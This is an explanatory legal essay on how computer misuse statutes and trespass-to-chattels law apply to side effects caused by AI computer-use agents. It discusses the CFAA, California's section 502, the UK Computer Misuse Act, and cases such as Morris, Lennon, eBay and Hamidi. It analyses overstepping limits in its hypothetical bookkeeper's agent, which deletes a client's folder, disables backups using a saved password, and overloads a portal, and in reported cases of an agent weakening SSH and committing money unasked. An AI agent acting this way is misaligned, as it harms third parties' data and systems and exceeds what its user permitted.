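# Legal limits on AI agents' side effects on other people's systems and data

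## What it means for an agent to interfere without permission

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software, such as by clicking, typing, running commands or calling online services. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies sell such agents to the public, and people use them for tasks such as filing documents, comparing flights and updating accounts. An agent sometimes causes a side effect, which is a change that its task did not call for. Often this annoys only the person who set the task. If it affects somebody else's files, accounts or servers, it may also be unlawful, because many countries restrict what people may do to a computer system or its data without permission from whoever is entitled to control it. Unauthorized interference is a general term for using, burdening or changing a system or data without that permission. Statutes and courts use narrower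 terms, whose meanings do not all match.

The rules on interfering with computers predate AI agents and were developed for human users. The main federal statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986, and the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act from 1990. American courts have also applied trespass to chattels, the tort (civil wrong) of intentionally interfering with another person's movable property, to computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a similar gap in the registration statement for its initial public offering, telling investors that existing law on agency, defective products and careless professionals grew up around human decisions. The company was writing about whether an agent's acts can create binding obligations for its user, but much the same difficulty arises when an agent deletes a file.

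### How a computer-use agent acts

The agent works in a cycle that Anthropic calls the agent loop, which repeats without input from the user. In the example in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual page for programmers, a user asks the model to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model receives a screenshot and replies with actions, such as left-clicking at a given point, typing some text or taking another screenshot. It has no direct connection to the computer, so a separate program, which the developer's customer runs, performs the actions in order and returns the results. The model then requests further actions or, once it determines that the task is complete, answers the user in text.

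Whoever runs the program between the model and the machine can refuse an action, which matters in deciding who is to blame, but the refusal has to come before the action runs. Anthropic warns programmers that a model can return several actions in one reply and so complete a multistep action in a single turn. A programmer who wants a human to confirm consequential actions should therefore put the check before each action.

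*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) lists four types of action an agent can take on a computer: mouse and keyboard input; direct use of interface elements, where the agent selects a button by its identifier in the page's code rather than its position; actions tailored to a particular task; and executable code. OpenAI recommends code for its GPT-6 Astra model. The model writes a script, and the customer's application runs it. A script can contain a loop that sends thousands of requests to a server while the user is away.

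Much of an agent's reach comes from its user's logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that reads pages, fills in forms and clicks links "using your existing logins", including on internal dashboards and suppliers' portals. When programmers connect the extension to Anthropic's coding tool, the agent can open any site where they are already signed in, but it pauses at login pages and hands over to the human. OpenAI's agent uses a browser on a remote computer without the user's saved passwords, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user signs in through a form whose contents the model cannot see, and the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. In both designs the agent acts inside an account opened for a person, and the website's operator may have no easy way to tell whether the agent or the person is acting.

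### Ability, instruction and permission

Most of the legal trouble comes from confusing what an agent can do, what its user told it to do, and what other people permit.

An agent's settings determine what it can do, but they do not settle whether the owner of the affected files agreed to it. At the launch of its desktop agent, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) told users that they choose which folders the agent can see and that it can read, edit and create files there. It also warned that the agent can delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret an instruction. On many file-sharing services, a person with the right to edit a folder can also empty it, whether or not the folder's owner agreed to that.

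Instructions in ordinary language are less precise than settings. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an instruction as an imperfect proxy for what the user wants, since a complete one would have to list every constraint and expectation. In the paper's leading example, a user wants a new account with limited privileges on a computer, which requires editing the settings of SSH, a standard program for logging in remotely. The agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, which weakens the security of every account, even though no attacker has tampered with anything. The paper distinguishes this from a plain mistake, such as hitting Delete after correctly working out that the user wanted to save. In the SSH case, the agent took deliberate steps toward a harmful result because it had misread the task.

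Engineers judge an agent's side effects mainly by what its user intended, but the legal problem is different. An agent can overstep its instructions without touching anyone else's system. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts how a man asked his agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. An agent can also interfere with a third party's computer while doing exactly what its user wants.

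Commercial safeguards mostly rely on the user's instructions or approval. In Claude in Chrome, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. Anthropic says *Claude Cowork* needs the user's approval before deleting anything. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. These checks would stop a good deal of damage, but if a file belongs to somebody else, the user may be the wrong person to ask. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) makes the broader point that computer science has given too little theoretical attention to third parties who deal with an agent, although they are central to agency law, the rules on when one person may act for another.

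Third parties have one crude defense, which is to block agents. OpenAI tells its users that each website decides whether to admit traffic from the cloud browser, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, banks have begun to shut external agents out of customers' accounts. Courts have disagreed for years about whether an owner who has not blocked access has thereby permitted it.

### A bookkeeper's agent

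Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an agent to tidy a shared drive and cut storage costs. This is an ordinary request. TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension, and it delivered convenience* describes giving the agent a Google Drive with close to 900 loose documents and spreadsheets, which it sorted into six main folders, tidying away nearly 50 duplicates. OpenAI's list of suitable tasks includes reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

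The bookkeeper's agent sorts the drive. It also does the following:

- (a) It deletes a client's folder. The client had shared the folder so that the firm could edit the records in it, but the firm does not own it.
- (b) It enters the client's cloud account with a password saved in the bookkeeper's browser, and switches off the account's backups, which cost money every month. The client had supplied the password so that the firm could download invoices.
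- (c) It sends thousands of requests to the client's web portal, to find out which files on the drive are duplicates, and slows the portal down for everybody else.

Nobody asked for any of this, yet each act serves the goal of a tidier or cheaper drive after a fashion.

The bookkeeper is the user, the person who gave the agent its task. The firm is the deployer, the organization that put the agent to use. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a government department that deploys an agent is tied to the agent's acts because it configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting for the department. The developer is the company that built the agent. These roles can overlap. A self-employed bookkeeper who subscribes to an agent is both user and deployer.

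The other party is the system owner, meaning whoever is entitled to decide who may use or change a computer, account or service. For the folder, the cloud account and the portal, that appears to be the client. But a hosting company runs the machines underneath the cloud account and may have its own terms about who can log in. Interference can also affect the people whose data is stored in these systems. If the deleted folder held payroll records, the client's employees have lost something too, and data protection law may give them rights.

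### Civil and criminal liability

The same act can expose a person or company to both a civil lawsuit and a criminal prosecution. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, but can also ask the court to order the defendant to stop. Contract claims depend on a promise between the parties, while tort claims, as CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* explains, most often arise between strangers and typically end in compensation. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes in order to punish, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than a civil claimant usually has to meet. CALI gives the example of a driver who causes serious harm and faces both a prosecution and a lawsuit. The CFAA also allows both.

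Liability then depends largely on what the defendant had in mind. Foster (2021) traces the principle that a crime generally requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act in *Mens Rea*, a guide written for the US Congress. American federal law has no standard vocabulary for the guilty mind. A national commission that reported in 1971 found 78 terms for it in the main federal criminal code alone. Courts and state legislatures have often turned to the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for criminal statutes.

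To intend something, in the plain sense, is to mean to do it or bring it about. A bookkeeper who orders the agent to delete the contents of the client's folder intends the deletion. The Model Penal Code calls this kind of intent "purpose" and ranks knowledge just below it. On Justice Elena Kagan's reading, reported in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, a person acts knowingly when aware that a result is practically certain to follow, whether or not he or she wants it.

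A person is reckless if they knowingly disregard a substantial and unjustified risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. If the bookkeeper had watched the agent delete the wrong files twice that week and then set it to work on the client's folder anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the bookkeeper was reckless.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a person can be negligent without noticing the risk. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The test's primary factors are how likely harm was, how severe it might be and how burdensome precautions would have been. Copying the client's folder before letting an agent reorganize it would have been a small burden for the firm. Tort law routinely deals with negligence, but Foster notes that it is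 uncommon as a basis for federal crimes, although a small class of regulatory offenses requires no guilty mind.

The Model Penal Code splits an offense into conduct, circumstances and results, and the required state of mind can differ for each, a distinction that becomes important with agents. In act (a), the conduct is deleting a folder, the missing permission is a circumstance, and the loss of the records is a result. A bookkeeper might intend the deletion while honestly believing that the folder belonged to the firm. That bookkeeper would have the state of mind required by a statute that demands intent only for the deletion, but not by one that also demands knowledge that permission was missing.

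### Five questions for any rule

Computer misuse statutes, tort doctrines and newer proposals about AI give different answers to the same five questions.

1. Whose permission counts? The bookkeeper approved the task and the firm had editing rights, but the client owned the folder and a hosting company ran the cloud service. A bank's customer may welcome an agent that the bank wants to keep out.

2. Does permission cover entry, or each act after entry? The client handed over a password for downloading invoices. One could say that anyone who holds a valid password is allowed in, and that whatever the account's settings allow is then allowed too. Or one could say that the permission ran out as soon as the agent went near the backups.

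3. What harm is needed? The deleted folder is gone unless someone kept a copy. Switching off backups destroys nothing on the day, though it may prove ruinous when a disk fails, and the slow portal recovers by itself. A legislature can forbid entry alone, or require damage, or set a minimum cost.

4. Whose state of mind does the court judge? The bookkeeper was at lunch. A manager at the firm chose the agent's settings months earlier, and engineers at the developer may have seen similar deletions in testing. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Jones and colleagues use that text to tell a deliberate harmful plan from a slip, while conceding that it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its choice. It is far from obvious what a court should make of such a text, when the offense was written with a human mind in view.

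5. Who is treated as the actor? The password was the bookkeeper's to use, the firm deployed the agent, and the developer's model selected the steps. Yao argues that the harmful path may be one that the user never fully chose and the developer could not specifically foresee. California has closed off one escape: its statute AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defense in itself. As Yao observes, that still leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

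## The first computer misuse laws, 1986 to 2001

Computer misuse statutes punish both entering a system and harming what is in it. The bookkeeper's agent did both when it got into a client's cloud account and deleted a folder it had technical permission to open. Lawmakers in the 1980s worried most about outsiders who break in and then do damage. Most of the damage offense in US federal law still depends on unauthorized access, so it applies poorly to an agent that already has access.

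### The federal offenses

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in 1984 and expanded it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes the damage offense added that year as aimed at malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service so that users cannot reach it. Congress has amended the statute many times since, most recently in 2020 to cover voting systems. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* contains the current text and amendment history. The statute defines seven offenses, of which those in paragraphs (a)(2) and (a)(5) are the most relevant to side effects.

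Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. Since 1996 the information can come from any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and so in practice nearly every machine on the internet. The offense does not require harm, so an intruder who reads a file without changing it can be guilty.

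The CFAA does not define "access". The legal scholar Orin Kerr showed how much this matters by asking whether someone who sends an email accesses the computers of the recipient's internet provider. The answer is no if we think of a computer as a place, because the sender has no sense of having entered it, but yes if we think of it as a machine, because it received and processed the email. On the second view, each of the thousands of requests that the bookkeeper's agent sent to the client's portal was an access.

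Section 1030(a)(5) is about harm, and it contains three offenses:

- (A) A person knowingly sends a program, a command or other data, or has it sent, and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer.
- (B) A person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage.
- (C) A person intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, causes damage and loss. The person need not have intended the harm or even been careless about it.

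Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Loss means a victim's reasonable costs, such as those of investigating what happened and restoring the data, plus lost revenue and other consequential costs if the offense interrupted a service. Deleting the client's folder is damage because it makes the data unavailable, and the hours the client spends rebuilding the records are loss.

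Penalties depend on the offender's state of mind. If the harm is serious enough, for example a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, a first offense carries up to ten years in prison under (A) and five under (B). Under (C), the maximum for a first offense is one year.

Subsection (g), which Congress added in 1994, also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction, but only if the conduct involved one of five listed kinds of harm. Four are unlikely to affect an ordinary business: interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers. The other is loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and a plaintiff who relies on that alone can recover only economic damages. A client who spent $3,000 restoring its folder would need another $2,000 of reasonable costs to have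 a federal claim.

The civil action is also of little use against mere carelessness. The plaintiff has to prove a violation of the statute, including the state of mind that the relevant offense requires. Since 2001, subsection (g) has also barred any action under it "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A developer whose agent deletes files because its engineers tested it badly would presumably argue that the agent is software. The bar covers only CFAA claims, so a victim can still bring an ordinary tort claim.

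### The gap for agents with valid logins

Offenses (B) and (C) both require access without authorization. Neither includes exceeding authorized access, although Congress used that phrase in (a)(2). This omission greatly affects which side effects the two offenses cover.

Under the statute, a person "exceeds authorized access" by entering with permission and then using that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. This definition covers altering somebody's records, but (a)(2) applies only to a person who obtains information, and the damage offenses do not use the phrase "exceeds authorized access."

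An agent might sign in with a valid password and destroy data that nobody told it to touch. If the password made the access authorized, only (A) can apply, because it requires unauthorized damage rather than unauthorized access. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later held in *United States v. Thomas*, a case about an administrator who sabotaged his employer's systems, that a person with full access can commit this offense. But (A) also requires that somebody intended the damage, and usually nobody intends a side effect. A user could therefore be reckless in giving an agent access to an account and still commit no damage offense under the CFAA.

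All of this assumes that a valid login amounts to authorization. Courts disagreed about that for years, and the Supreme Court only partly settled it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

The gap comes partly from the 1986 amendments. The 1984 statute also covered people who entered a government computer with authorization and then used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", but the amendments removed those words. Even the 1984 version would not have covered most side effects, because it required the person to knowingly modify or destroy information.

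Leaving the law this way is defensible, because employees often delete the wrong file and few people would want each such mistake to be a potential federal crime. An employer can discipline or dismiss a careless employee, and a client can sue for breach of contract. But the statute gives the same protection to someone who runs an unsupervised program on other people's records.

### *United States v. Morris*

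The best-known early prosecution under the CFAA concerned a program that did far more harm than its author intended. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wanted to demonstrate how weak the security of computer networks was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It could enter a computer through a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, or a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, or by rapidly guessing passwords.

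Morris intended the worm to use little computing time, escape notice and not interfere with anyone's work. Multiple copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy before installing itself. He worried that other programmers would defeat the worm by setting their machines to give a false "yes" to this check, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway at every seventh "yes".

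Morris released the worm on November 2, 1988, from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. He badly underestimated how many times it would check the same machine. Each copy disappeared when its host shut down, but that usually happened only once every week or two, and new copies arrived much faster. Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

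The main issue on appeal was what Morris had to intend. The version of (a)(5) then in force applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the government had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers. The government argued that the word applied only to the access.

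The court agreed with the government, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 statute put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and used the word only once, before "accesses". Some of the legislative history supported Morris. A Senate report described the offense as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The judges thought the provision's text, structure and purpose outweighed those remarks.

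Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could send mail to other machines or look up their users. The court answered that he had not used the mail and lookup programs for anything related to their intended function, but had exploited holes in them to enter other computers. It held that permission to use some computers on the network was no defense for entering others. The court also approved the trial judge's refusal to define "authorization" for the jury, on the ground that the word is in common use and has no technical or ambiguous meaning, a view that later litigation has undermined.

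Congress rewrote (a)(5) in 1994 and again in 1996, when it created the three offenses, so the provision that Morris violated no longer exists. His case remains most relevant to (C), which Congress wrote to require intent for the access but no state of mind for the harm. In (A), "intentionally" stands directly before "causes damage", so the method of reading that the court used against Morris would help a defendant charged under (A).

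Even where the reasoning still applies, it is of limited use to a prosecutor in a case involving an agent. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines and chose the methods himself, though he did not expect so much harm. The bookkeeper asked for a tidy drive and did not expect the agent to enter the client's cloud account at all. According to the Senate report quoted in *Morris*, Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The Second Circuit also treated every copy of the worm as Morris's own act, which he did not dispute, but a user whose agent chose its own way in would dispute it.

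### California's broader statute

California enacted its Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) in 1987 as section 502 of the Penal Code. Justia's *2024 California Code, Penal Code Section 502* (2024) resolves Kerr's puzzle by defining access in terms of what happens at the machine. Access means gaining entry to a computer's resources, instructing them, communicating with them or causing them to process data.

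Section 502(c)(4) applies to a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission adds, alters, damages, deletes, or destroys any data". The words "without permission" apply to what the person does to the data, so the access itself can be lawful. An agent with a valid login that deletes a client's folder without permission therefore falls within the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has read the statute in much the same way. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* reports that the court decided in *United States v. Christensen* that section 502 is aimed at unauthorized use, copying or manipulation of information rather than unauthorized access as such.

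What the defendant has to know is less clear. "Knowingly" stands next to "accesses", as "intentionally" did in the statute under which Morris was convicted. If a California court read the sentence the same way, a person who knew about the access could be liable for a deletion they never expected. The court would not have to follow *Morris*, and it might hesitate to convict anyone of a possible felony on that basis. The argument seems easier to make in a civil suit.

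Other parts of section 502(c) cover knowingly disrupting, using or accessing computer services without permission. Several apply to a person who "causes" the access or disruption, which makes it harder for a user to argue that the agent, not the user, carried out the act. Subdivision (h) exempts acts that are reasonably necessary to a person's work assignment. Sorting the shared drive was the bookkeeper's job, but it is hard to see why deleting the client's records was reasonably necessary for that.

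Section 502's civil action favors plaintiffs more than its federal counterpart does. The owner or lessee of the affected system or data can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum, and can recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether anything had changed. The court may award attorney's fees, and may add punitive damages for a willful violation if the plaintiff proves malice, fraud or oppression. These terms may help explain why plaintiffs have also invoked section 502 in litigation against OpenAI.

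### The Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that. Section 17 defines access to include altering, erasing, copying, using or displaying data, so a person who deletes a file has accessed it under the Act.

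Permission is equally specific. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and does not have consent for it from someone who is. The client gave the firm a password to download invoices, and changing the backup settings looks like a different kind of access. A valid password therefore gives the firm much less protection from liability here than it does under the CFAA's damage offenses.

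Section 3 makes it an offense to do an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorized, and either intending to cause one of several results or being reckless about causing one. These include impairing the operation of a computer or program, hindering access to data and making data unreliable. Temporary impairment is enough, and a person who causes an act to be done counts as doing it. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA, added later, provides heavier sentences if the act causes or risks serious damage to interests such as human welfare or the economy.

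Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 originally required an intent to modify the contents of a computer and thereby impair it. Parliament extended the offense to reckless impairment through the Police and Justice Act 2006, and the change took effect in England and Wales in October 2008. Unlike the reckless damage offense in the CFAA, the amended offense does not require unauthorized access to the computer. Recklessness is enough for the harm, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorized. A bookkeeper who honestly thinks that the whole drive belongs to the firm therefore does not commit the offense, however carelessly he or she supervises the agent.

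The Act also raises an awkward question about whose permission counts on a rented server. Under section 3, consent must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. But the client decides what happens to a folder on the server, while the hosting company looks after the machine.

The Act appears not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, the latest change shown in the official text dated from February 2023 and concerned magistrates' sentencing powers. A month earlier, the official page for *Computer Misuse Act 1990, Section 3* listed no changes waiting to be added. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative program, included reform of the Act in the National Security Bill. DLA Piper's *The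 King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists new police powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order, and a promise to help security professionals. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy adviser, told The Record that the protection proposed for security researchers was "much narrower" than they had hoped.

### *DPP v Lennon* and implied consent

English law treats the owner of a server as having consented to website visits and emails by setting up the system to receive them, even though most visitors and senders have never asked for permission. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court of Justice considered how far this consent goes.

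David Lennon was 16 when the insurance company Domestic and General dismissed him after three months. In January 2004 he downloaded a program called Avalanche and set it to "mail until stopped". It flooded the company with emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. The judgment gives the number as about five million in one place and half a million in others. Prosecutors charged Lennon under the original section 3. A district judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that the company had configured its servers to receive email and had therefore authorized every message.

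The High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack compared the company to a householder, who allows the public to walk up the garden path but does not agree to have the letter box choked with rubbish. He refused to consider the emails individually, because Lennon had set them all off with one action and for one purpose. The company's consent plainly did not cover messages sent to interrupt its system. To test whether Lennon knew this, the judge suggested asking what answer he would have expected if he had asked the company before starting the program.

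Lord Justice Keene agreed, but he put more weight on quantity. An owner who leaves a server open may have consented to emails that are merely unwanted, but has not consented to so many, sent so fast, that they are likely to overwhelm the server.

The two approaches gave the same result in Lennon, but they can give different results for an agent. The bookkeeper's agent sent its requests to find duplicate files, and nobody wanted to disrupt the portal, so a court that looked only for a disruptive purpose would find none. On Lord Justice Keene's approach, the requests could be unauthorized because of their volume alone, although the prosecution would still have to prove that the bookkeeper knew they were unauthorized.

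### The European minimum

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) requires its members to create certain computer offenses. Both the United States and the United Kingdom have ratified it. Article 4 covers damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system's functioning by any of those acts or by inputting or transmitting data. Neither offense depends on how the person gained access to the system. Both require the person to act intentionally and "without right", and a country may limit the Article 4 offense to cases of serious harm.

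EU Directive 2013/40 contains the same two offenses, system interference (Article 4) and data interference (Article 5). Member states must criminalize both, at least in cases that are not minor. Conduct is "without right" if national law does not permit it, or if neither the owner nor another holder of rights in all or part of the system has authorized it. A client who controls one folder on somebody else's server could be such a rights holder.

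These are minimum rules, so a country can also punish recklessness, as the United Kingdom does. The directive also requires countries to be able to hold a company liable when poor supervision by its management allows someone under its authority to commit an offense for its benefit. Even when an AI agent causes the harm, this provision applies only if a person intentionally committed the offense.

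### The bookkeeper's agent under three statutes

The table shows which offenses would be open if a person had done each act by hand.

| Act | CFAA | CDAFA | Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deleting the client's shared folder | (a)(5)(A), with intent to damage | (c)(4), deletion without permission | Sections 1 and 3, if consent to editing did not include deletion |
| (b) Switching off backups with a password given for invoices | (a)(5)(A), with intent; (a)(2), (B) and (C) only if the password did not authorize the entry | (c)(4), alteration without permission | Section 1, access of a kind not allowed; section 3, impairing a program |
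| (c) Slowing the client's portal | (a)(5)(A), with intent | (c)(5), knowing disruption | Section 3, if consent did not extend to that volume |

Act (b) is also difficult because no data has been lost yet. A prosecutor could argue that a backup program that no longer runs is itself impaired, which seems a reasonable reading of both the CFAA and section 3. A client suing under the CFAA would still need to show $5,000 of loss, and switching the backups on again costs very little.

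But the agent did all of this while the bookkeeper was at lunch, so the bookkeeper had neither the intent required by (a)(5)(A) nor the knowledge required by the Computer Misuse Act. It would change little if the bookkeeper had already watched the agent delete the wrong files twice that week. Under the CFAA, recklessness counts only after an unauthorized entry, and the firm had the right to open the shared folder. In England, recklessness would count, but only if the bookkeeper also knew that the deletion was unauthorized. The client's best hope under these statutes is a civil claim in California for the deleted folder, which depends on a court deciding that "knowingly" applies only to the access.

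## Trespass to computers as property, from 1996

Trespass to chattels, or movable property, does not require that the defendant intended damage or knew that permission was missing. The computer misuse statutes require one or the other, so they mostly do not apply to the bookkeeper. This difference makes the tort attractive to the victim of a side effect. But American courts usually want proof of real harm, and few plaintiffs rely on the tort. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a doctrine that website owners may invoke against automated visitors in rare cases.

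### Intentional contact and harm

The usual statement of the rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which dates from 1965. Under section 217, a person commits a trespass by intentionally taking a chattel from its possessor, or by intentionally using or "intermeddling with" it while someone else possesses it. Section 218 limits when the trespasser has to pay. Taking the thing away is enough by itself. For anything less, the possessor must show one of the following:

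- The trespass impaired the chattel's condition, quality or value.
- The possessor lost the use of it for a substantial time.
- The trespass injured the possessor, or harmed some other person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest.

Trespass requires an intent to meddle with the thing. A person has that intent if meddling is their purpose, or if they know that their act is substantially certain to result in it. They need not know that the thing belongs to someone else or that its owner objects. In *Ranson v. Kitner*, an Illinois case from the 1880s, hunters shot a dog they mistook for a wolf. Although they had acted in good faith, the court made them pay for the dog because they had meant to shoot that animal. If a bullet had ricocheted into a dog they never saw, hitting it would have been accidental and the owner would have had to prove negligence.

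A user who tells an agent to delete a particular folder, wrongly believing that the firm owns it, is in the same position as the hunters. The Restatement makes an exception for mistakes that the owner induced, so a client who labeled its only set of records "old copies" might have trouble suing over their deletion.

### From phone lines to web crawlers

In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), the defendants used a program to dial into a long-distance telephone carrier's system and search for authorization codes that would let them make free calls. The program overburdened the system and some subscribers could not get a line, as the Supreme Court of California later recounted in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). The defendants never went near the equipment, so the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether there had been any physical contact. It held that their electronic signals were tangible enough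 for a trespass.

A federal court in Ohio extended the idea to junk email the next year, in *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*. Cyber Promotions sent bulk advertising to customers of CompuServe, an internet provider, and continued after CompuServe told it to stop and tried to filter out the messages. A CompuServe witness said that such mailings filled disk space and drained processing power. The court reasoned that the equipment was valuable to CompuServe because it served subscribers, so mail that used up its capacity reduced its value even if it did no physical damage. The court also counted the loss of customers' goodwill. Critics objected that lost goodwill harmed CompuServe's business, not its computers, and this objection has remained a difficulty for plaintiffs.

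The case closest to a computer-use agent is *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. It built its database with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies information from them, and the crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. The companies disagreed about what share of eBay's traffic this was:

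| | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests eBay received | Up to 1.53% | At most 1.11% |
| Share of data eBay transferred | Up to 1.10% | At most 0.70% |

eBay had allowed the crawling for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a license. When the talks failed and the crawling resumed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge went around the blocks by routing its requests through other computers. eBay put its losses at between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, but it got there by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of its whole system. Judge Ronald Whyte thought the calculation flawed, because eBay had not identified any extra cost or any interruption that the crawler caused.

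The judge granted a preliminary injunction anyway. He reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could continue, other companies would send crawlers too, and together they could slow eBay's system or crash it. California law did not require eBay to wait for that to happen.

The judge rejected Bidder's Edge's argument that nobody can trespass on a public website, because eBay's servers were private property to which eBay gave the public conditional access. The judge added that even if Bidder's Edge had permission for individual queries, it exceeded that permission by making them repeatedly, as a robot does. The High Court reasoned similarly about the flood of emails in *Lennon*. But eBay objected to the constant crawling, and had been willing to let Bidder's Edge search its site in response to requests from users. An agent's lookup of one item for one person resembles the access that eBay was prepared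 to license.

### *Intel v. Hamidi* and the need for harm

Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to Intel employees over 21 months, criticizing how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of addresses, perhaps as many as 35,000. He did not break through any security barrier, and he took people off his list when they asked. After Intel demanded in writing that he stop, he sent another round, and he evaded its filters by using different computers. Intel gave up its claim for damages and asked only for an order to stop him, which two lower courts approved.

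The Supreme Court of California reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. Justice Kathryn Werdegar's majority opinion held that the tort requires actual or threatened injury to the computer system, or to the possessor's legal interest in it. Hamidi's emails had temporarily used some of Intel's processing power and storage, but Intel showed no measurable loss, and its computers had worked as intended. Employees lost time reading the messages, but because of their content, not any effect on the computers. Intel could not rely on the hours its staff spent trying to block the emails either, because then any plaintiff could create an injury by spending money to prevent one.

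The *Hamidi* majority explained the earlier cases as ones in which the defendant had interfered with a system's functioning or threatened to. America Online, for example, had sued one bulk mailer that allegedly sent more than 60 million messages in ten months and another that allegedly sent more than 92 million in seven. Judge Whyte had also written in *eBay* that the law gives nobody a right to use even a small part of someone else's capacity. The majority said this would be wrong as a complete statement of the law, but it accepted that eBay had faced a threat of real harm if many others sent crawlers too. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) treats *Hamidi* as a rejection of *eBay*'s approach to economic harm. That reading is fair, but *Hamidi* left the argument about imitators intact. The argument could matter again for agents, because an agent that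 places a trivial load on a website for one person may have millions of users.

Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, counted between 48,000 and 210,000 messages, since each email went to thousands of people. She calculated that deleting 200,000 of them, at six seconds each, would take about 333 hours. She also argued that a chattel can lose value to its owner without any physical change, citing the Restatement's example of a toothbrush that a stranger has used. Justice Mosk, joined by Chief Justice Ronald George, pointed out that the Restatement denies damages for harmless meddling partly because possessors can use reasonable force to protect their things, whereas Intel had tried the electronic equivalent, blocking the messages, and failed.

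Both dissenting judges also pointed out that the majority's rule creates an awkward incentive, because a company that buys enough spare capacity to absorb unwanted traffic loses the claim it would have had with weaker servers. The majority worried that if every unwanted contact were a trespass, people would need advance permission from the owner of every server their messages might pass through. Mark Lemley, a law professor, had raised this concern on behalf of a group of academics. Requiring such permission seems to me too heavy a burden to impose to protect Intel from six emails.

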